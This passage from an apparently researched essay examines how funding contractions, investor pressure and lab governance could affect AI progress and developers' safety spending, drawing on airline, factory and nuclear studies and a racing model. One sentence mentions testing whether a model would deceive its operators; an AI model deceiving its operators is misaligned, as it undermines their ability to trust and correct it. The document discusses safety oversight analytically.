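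A wider contraction could start without anyone defaulting. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has about $27 billion of debt and brings in $1.12 for every $1 due to lenders, so an 11% fall in its income would use up the margin. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta, it also lowered its outlook for the debt of Hyperion and a second Meta project in Texas. Schmedders (2026) argues in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that a single customer's spending cut could hit investors who thought they had made separate bets.

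### From a refused loan to a weaker model

If a bank refuses a loan for a data centre today, the effect on computing capacity comes a year or two later, when the data centre would have opened. Until then, projects that are already funded keep adding chips, so AI models could keep improving quickly for some time after a crash.

When computing power is short, labs probably cut research first, because customers pay for the rest. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 36% for experiments and 4% for final training runs. If it loses a fifth of its compute and protects both its customers and its final runs, compute for experiments falls from 36% to 16% of the original total, a drop of more than half. The next model might still arrive on time, but the lab would have tested far fewer ideas for the one after it.

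The effect on prices depends on why funding fell. If lenders pull back while customers still want more AI, compute stays scarce, and developers have to raise prices or limit use. If customers leave first, chip rents fall, and any lab that still has money can experiment cheaply.

Researchers would also move. AI companies pay them partly in shares, so a falling share price cuts their pay, and a richer company can hire them away. Researchers who move take most of their knowledge with them, so the field loses less than the company they leave. The field loses more if people leave AI research or if a team that worked well together breaks up.

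Several things would soften the effect of a funding contraction. If a data centre went bankrupt, its chips would go to a new owner who could rent them out for less. Most of the chips are also fairly new. The four biggest builders have nearly tripled their spending in two years, and if spending had grown at that pace for five years, about 70% of what they bought over that period would be less than two years old. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, with help from AI models, which already write most of the code at the leading labs.

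### How long would the delay be?

Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute, fivefold a year, allows a rough calculation. Better algorithms have added gains of around 200% a year, or a tripling, according to the Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast. If the two simply multiply, the "effective" computing power behind the best models grows 15-fold a year. With slower growth, the same progress takes longer:

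| Assumption | Compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | ×5 | ×3 | 12 months |
| Less money for chips | ×2 | ×3 | 18 months |
| Fewer experiments too | ×2 | ×2 | 23 months |
| AI speeds up research | ×2 | ×5 | 14 months |
| Compute stops growing | ×1 | ×3 | 30 months |

The last column is ln 15 divided by the logarithm of the new combined growth rate. If compute stopped growing for two years and then returned to its old rate, AI would end up about 14 months behind the trend.

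Nobody knows how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the table's weakness. Researchers find many improvements by running experiments that use compute, and some improvements only help large models. AI-assisted research needs chips too. Even without a crash, the fivefold rate would have slowed eventually, since spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

The 2022 superforecasters' answers implied a far longer delay, about 40 years in Cotra's model, and slow growth in spending was the biggest cause. But the forecasters expected spending to grow slowly until 2050, which is more like a permanent loss of interest than a crash. A crash as short as the one in September would hardly affect AI's capabilities.

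### Would investors force the labs to stop racing?

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a post on LessWrong from spring 2025, makes the case that investors could slow AI by changing what the labs work on. It was a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion within a year on revenue of only $26 billion. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Share prices imply that investors expect AI to be about as valuable as web search. OpenAI was worth $260 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion, although Anthropic's models seemed better at programming, so investors must have been paying for OpenAI's consumer brand.
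2. Investors tolerate losses in good times, but sooner or later a recession or a falling market will make them demand profits.
3. Building an AI that can do AI research earns nothing until it succeeds. The money is in office tasks such as customer service, which need different skills.
4. Labs will therefore move people and computing power into products, and progress will slow.

The post expected this turn towards profit within 12 to 18 months, so by autumn 2026 at the latest.

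Revenue results count against the first and third steps of the post's argument. Anthropic now takes in far more than OpenAI, and it went public at a higher valuation than OpenAI was seeking. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, although the post called selling to them the hard route. They pay for programming in particular, which an AI also needs to be good at to help with AI research. A lab that pursues profit by building a better AI programmer has therefore had to choose between products and research less sharply than the post assumed, if at all.

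The second step still looks sound for some companies. Suppliers to the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November, Schmedders reports, and investors became choosier about OpenAI, whose customers covered only about half its costs. Yet Anthropic raised more than $80 billion that November. Investors who want profits may move their money to the lab closest to making them.

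One reader replied to the post that OpenAI was already trying every obvious way to raise revenue, so the main way to improve profits would be to cut research. This is a better argument for a slowdown than the post's own because it holds even if products and research need the same skills. Another reader suggested that if money ran short, frontier AI might survive only inside large, profitable technology companies or with state backing.

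### Why big owners have an advantage

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on research, that is 10% of its revenue when customers pay it $50 billion a year, and all of its revenue when they pay $5 billion. A lab with less revenue can spend less on research, but then it has to sell an inferior model.

Cheap borrowing adds to the advantage. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. On a $1 billion loan repaid over five years, the first owes $244 million a year and the second $298 million, so the second must earn 22% more from its chips to cover its payments. A company with weak credit can reduce this disadvantage by signing customers with strong credit. Rike and Buchanan say that 96% of CoreWeave's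 debt costs about 7%, because most of its customers have top credit ratings.

Companies that design their own chips also have an advantage when chips are scarce. Google can decide how many of its chips to keep, while a new lab has to wait for supply or pay the market rate. Suppliers that own shares in a lab have a further reason to favour it, since they would lose both an investment and a customer if it failed. Amazon and Google both supply and own shares in Anthropic, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

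But those shareholdings can also keep the number of labs up. Amazon might support Anthropic through a bad year partly to avoid depending on Google's or OpenAI's models.

### The mergers and failures so far

Elon Musk's xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK. The deal gave xAI a parent with other businesses and easier access to lenders, though Musk controlled both companies, so this was not a rival buying a failing lab. SpaceX borrowed $25 billion soon after going public in June and another $40 billion in the autumn. Its shareholders now bear xAI's losses, including those who invested mainly for the rocket business.

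SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor. DevOps.com reported in December that SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build, after xAI's models. The deal gives SpaceX a product that programmers already use.

Character.AI, which offers AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October. Futurism reported that it was once worth over $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company says a buyer won its platform at auction in December for just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation, pending court approval. The service is meant to keep running. The lawsuits make this a poor example of a company brought down by tight credit, but it does show how little an AI company may sell for. Character.AI had few hard assets, and 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot.

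More failures are likely among the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI chips. The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030, Mills reports. Musk has warned that hundreds could fail, according to 金融界, though his company SpaceX also rents out chips and would gain from fewer competitors. These failures would mostly change who owns the data centres, as the telecom bankruptcies changed who owned the fibre. The number of companies developing frontier models could stay the same.

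### What keeps smaller developers alive

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips. Mills reports that some companies are already turning to such models to save money, and a funding squeeze would encourage more to do so. It would also make new open-weight models harder to fund, since their developers give away what cost them the most to make. Models already released would remain available even if their developers went bankrupt.

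The best open-weight models are Chinese. Their developers depend less on American lenders, and China's government and internet companies have their own reasons to keep funding them. A Wall Street crash would therefore hurt them less than their American competitors, although American chip controls limit how much they could take advantage of it.

New labs can still raise money on their founders' reputations. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which planned no product before superintelligence, at $32 billion in 2025. Without customers, such a lab wouldn't lose sales in a recession, but it would have no revenue to cover its expenses if investors stopped funding it.

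Competition law can block an outright purchase. In 2022 Nvidia dropped its plan to buy the chip designer Arm after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. But the law is weakest in a crash, because American regulators may allow a merger if the company being bought would otherwise fail and has no more suitable buyer. Companies can also avoid a formal takeover, as Google did in 2024 when it hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

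### Who would own the labs after a crash?

A long contraction could end in three ways, and different signs would point to each:

| Outcome | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Cash-rich companies buy the labs | Suppliers turn loans into shares; a lab sells exclusive rights to its models; regulators accept that a lab would otherwise fail |
| A government rescues or controls them | Loan guarantees or large advance purchases; a public stake in a lab; officials choosing who may buy it |
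| Many smaller developers survive | Chip rents fall while use keeps growing; customers switch to open-weight models; small labs still raise money |

The biggest labs are too expensive to buy at present. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than half the average value of the four big builders in March 2026. Its price would have to fall a long way to make a takeover affordable, and its cash gives it time to cut spending before it needs a buyer. OpenAI has less protection. If it ran short of cash, Microsoft and its other large backers could put in more money in exchange for more control, and OpenAI might remain a separate company in name only.

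A government would be more likely to support a struggling lab if the only available buyer were foreign, or if the armed forces had come to rely on the lab's models. It could buy a minority stake, as the United States did with Intel, or guarantee the lab's debts, without taking over the whole company.

Small developers would do best in a contraction caused only by overbuilding, because compute would be cheap and they would still have customers. They would do worst in a credit squeeze like the one in October, when Microsoft could borrow $25 billion at about half the interest rate Volta paid.

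## Does the source of a developer's money change what it spends on safety?

A lab that had to borrow at the rate Volta paid would have less to spend on everything, including safety. Nobody can yet check whether AI developers in that position skimp on safety, because there are few of them and most are young. Economists have instead studied airlines, factories and nuclear plants, which have been through good and bad years for decades and have records of their accidents.

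### Accidents when money is short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether low profits led to more accidents the following year. Rose used the previous year's profits because an accident can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), its expected accident rate fell by 7.4%. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

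This basic result was only marginally significant. It became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which counts against the idea that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The effect seemed to come from the smaller airlines, and profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may have been less short of money, or that regulators may have watched them more closely.

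Airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Madsen's research on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). Each 10% gap from the profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on maintenance, because a small saving can decide whether they reach it.

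Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched official injury records for individual American workplaces with the owners' financial accounts for 2002–09. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with about 5.6% more injuries the following year.

Companies with a lot of debt might simply do more dangerous work, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that suddenly changed companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They compared workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners did not. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cuts injuries by roughly 8% to 12%.

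Not all the evidence agrees. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, though their sample was small and they counted inspectors' findings rather than injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw found a link between cash flow and injuries in ordinary years, but it disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time, so the three cash shocks are their better evidence.

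They argue that safety spending is easy to postpone when a manager needs cash now, because its benefits come slowly and consist of accidents that don't happen. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision made under pressure to cut costs not to replace a worn valve.

A few studies examine who supplies a company's money rather than how much it has. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain the power to press for cuts. Caskey and Ozel found in 2017 that injuries rise at listed companies that just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injuries fell after private-equity firms bought companies, which they attribute to relief from short-term pressure.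 Buyouts usually add debt, which should have increased injuries, so an owner's patience may matter as much as the debt.

### Reactors that had to earn a profit

When American states deregulated their electricity markets around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold and left price regulation with reactors that stayed under it, before and after the sales. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors. These events are rare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

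A reactor costs little to run once built, so the owner loses a lot of profit each day it is unexpectedly shut down. Hausman thinks this gave the new owners a reason to maintain the plants better, whereas a regulated utility could pass many of its costs on to customers. But her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, and that nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

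Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. The estimated effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. So the sales may not have improved safety, but there is little evidence that profit-seeking owners made these reactors more dangerous.

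### Paying only for losses you can bear

A company that cares only about profit will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the loss the company expects to avoid. Limited liability caps that loss, because shareholders can lose only what they invested.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A $200 million precaution that halved that chance would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so society should want it.

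| Who decides | Most they can lose | Worth paying to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of a company with $10 billion of assets and $8 billion of debt | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Owners of the same company without debt | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Owners of a company worth $1 trillion | $100 billion | $500 million |

Only the trillion-dollar company buys the precaution, which is a reason to want rich owners if courts can make them pay damages. But a large company can sometimes put a risky business in a separate subsidiary and lose only what it invested.

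Lenders to the indebted company have $8 billion at stake, so in theory they should insist on more safety than its owners want. Evidence from cases where borrowers broke their loan terms suggests that lenders press for spending cuts instead, perhaps because they worry more about next year's payment than about an accident with a 1% chance of happening.

In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer applies the same reasoning to the 2011 Fukushima disaster. He argues that huge earthquakes and tsunamis hit that coast every century, and that Tokyo Electric built reactors there anyway because it would never have had to pay the full cost of a meltdown. But we can't tell from this case whether a different owner would have chosen a safer site.

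Even the owners of a very valuable company would spend far too little to prevent the worst outcomes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for the whole country. A 1% chance of losing all of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion flotation value would cost its shareholders an expected $15 billion, less than 1/2,000 of the $34 trillion.

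The $100,000 is more than a year of US output per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year, but spending that much is worthwhile only if it would reduce the risk. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even when he gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, nearly three times the combined annual rate at which customers were paying Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter. The labs' revenue could not cover that, so taxpayers would have to pay most of it. Jones's calculation covers how much society should be willing to spend, but not whether anyone knows how to spend $300 billion a year on AI safety well.

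### Eighty deaths and a law on brakes

Britain's railways had private shareholders, paying customers and legal liability. From 1846, the families of people killed through a company's negligence could sue it. Parliament still had to force some railways to buy basic safety equipment.

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so the engine could take the front ones over the hill first. Every carriage had brakes, but they worked only while connected to the engine. The rear carriages rolled back down the hill into the next train, and 80 people died.

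Two known precautions, automatic brakes and block signalling, would probably have prevented the deaths. Automatic brakes come on when a train divides. Block signalling keeps a second train out of a section of track until the first has left it, whereas trains on the Armagh line left at timed intervals. Government inspectors had recommended both precautions for years. Many larger companies had already installed block signalling, but others objected to the cost.

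Less than three months after the accident, Parliament passed a law that let the Board of Trade order every passenger railway to adopt block signalling and automatic continuous brakes. The companies still paid for the equipment, but none could now save money by refusing to buy what its rivals had bought, and investors could no longer treat the spending as a manager's choice.

### Racing with someone else's money

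AI developers may also have to choose between being careful and being first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and the winner's *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

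A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term *e* measures how much the team hates losing to that rival.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. To overtake, the weaker team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and that is also about what it can expect to get. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stay behind as long as

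*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 if *e* is 1, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the chance is 60%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

The funders could affect *e*. Someone whose whole fortune is in one lab loses badly if another wins, while someone with equal stakes in both should hardly care which one wins. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and promised money to OpenAI, so as a shareholder it has less reason to want a reckless race between them. But a race also makes both labs buy more of the computing power Amazon sells them, and Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes.

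The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, but at the reactors Hausman studied, safety and output improved together. If customers avoid unreliable AI, safety work could help a developer win. In the model, adding teams can also increase the danger, so mergers between labs might reduce it.

### Who can overrule the investors?

| | Who chooses the directors | What outside shareholders can do |
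|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects a majority, and the founders control the vote for the rest | Vote, but generally without affecting the result |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Cannot appoint or remove directors |
| Google DeepMind | It has no board of its own that answers to shareholders; its parent Alphabet controls it | Vote at Alphabet, where two founders hold about half the votes |

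Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this was not enough because the law permits directors to consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests.

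Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, their share is voted the way public shareholders vote theirs. The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

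Public shareholders would then gain some influence, but slowly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used to slow hostile takeovers.

It is less clear who could stop a dangerous product. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can block company decisions. But in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, says he has seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide on risky releases.

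*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's rules were not public as of early October. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current members are a former Federal Reserve chairman, a global health executive, a physicist and the head of a national security think tank.

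OpenAI gives a committee a clearer power to block releases. The OpenAI foundation owns 26% of the business and can remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, however, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though Stokel-Walker notes that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

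OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on such rules. In November 2023 its non-profit board fired Altman, which it had the authority to do. Investors had no vote, but they put heavy pressure on the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back in four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dispute was about trust rather than safety, so the episode shows how investors could override a safety decision but doesn't test whether they would.

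Google DeepMind has fewer formal protections. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more independence and that Google had refused. Alphabet's managers can change DeepMind's budget or safety policies without asking an outside trustee. But DeepMind does not have to persuade new investors every year, and Alphabet has a profitable business that an AI disaster would put at risk.

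Anthropic's investors can also put pressure on the company without votes. Google can delay part of its promised investment if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and employees' pay falls when the share price does.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

In its original safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and promised regular public reports on risk instead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe.

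This is close to the race model, in which a team with a small lead can't take many safety precautions without losing that lead. But every developer can use the same argument. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus: Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but slow down only if the whole industry does.

There is no public evidence that investors demanded the change, and Anthropic made it nine months before selling shares to the public. A lab funded by donations would have faced the same competitors, but donors could not have paid for a frontier lab in 2026. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier needs investors, who are unlikely to supply billions to a company that may stop while its competitors continue. The need for money may have influenced the decision even if no investor mentioned it.

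On 18 November, the day Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The signers, who included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

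The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Investors bought the shares anyway, and the price rose the next day.

### Nobody publishes a safety budget

No frontier lab is known to publish regular, audited figures for its safety spending, so it is nearly impossible to test directly whether the source of a lab's money affects that spending. Rose could compare airlines' profits with their accidents, but outsiders can't even see whether a lab spends more on safety after a good year.

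OpenAI came closest to naming an amount for safety. In July 2023 it promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

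Any published figure for safety spending would depend heavily on what the developer counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product, and a company could count the whole cost as safety spending. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies in other industries do not generally track their safety spending either. It would be harder to inflate a count of the computing power and staff assigned to work with no commercial use, such as testing whether a model would deceive its operators.

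### What could make caution pay

A listed company has to describe its main risks and publish accounts, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which a private company would not have had to tell investors. But the duty to disclose a risk does not require the company to reduce it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

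Reporting quarterly results adds the pressure to meet forecasts that Caskey and Ozel found in other industries. Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's managers for missing a forecast, so the company may face less of this pressure than most listed companies.

Revenue from customers can give a developer a reason to prevent some failures. Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a fault that took its models offline for a week could cost it more than $1 billion. Reactor owners have a similar reason to avoid shutdowns, but no US regulator has the power to close an unsafe AI model as it would an unsafe reactor. Business customers also care far more about a wrong invoice or a leaked file than about a catastrophe that would hurt everyone else as well.

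Insurers could charge careless developers more, as they do careless drivers, but only if they are willing to insure AI developers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Lawsuits can take no more from a developer than the company is worth, and people who win damages from a bankrupt company are usually paid after its secured lenders.

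Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House had arranged a voluntary agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors start.

It matters who pays those auditors. In Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Similarly, Arthur Andersen restated Insull's profits when it was working for his bankers. An AI company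 that can choose and dismiss its own auditor has a good chance of getting a lenient one.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

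The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can more easily act against a company that breaks a public safety promise than one that never made any. That could lead companies to keep their promises, or to make fewer of them. Minimum standards for every developer, like those the 1889 railway law set for railways, would avoid this problem.

### Would safety teams go first in a downturn?

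During the technology industry's layoffs of 2022 and 2023, several companies cut teams that worked on the harms of their products. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, Twitter dismissed most of its ethical AI team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs. But these companies cut many other teams too, and nobody has shown that ethics staff lost their jobs at a higher rate than other employees. Microsoft also kept a separate office that set its AI rules. Such closures aren't limited to downturns, since OpenAI closed its superintelligence safety team during a boom.

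The studies of airlines and factories make cuts to safety spending plausible, particularly at smaller companies with a lot of debt, but applying them to AI is conjecture. Pilots and factory owners know roughly what maintenance prevents, whereas AI researchers disagree about which safety work helps. Companies would probably protect work that customers notice, such as stopping a model from leaking private data, and more readily cut research on dangers that no current model poses.

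A lab could protect its safety research by cutting its other experiments only a little more. In the earlier example, a lab that lost a fifth of its computing power had to cut experiments from 36% to 16% of its original computing power. Suppose a tenth of those experiments were for safety. If the lab shared the cut equally, all experiments would fall by 56%. If it spared the safety work completely, the others would fall by 62%.

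A downturn might also reduce the danger by slowing the development of more powerful models, which would give a smaller safety team more time. That helps only if rivals slow down too. If a downturn hit OpenAI much harder than Google, OpenAI would have less money for safety and more reason to hurry.
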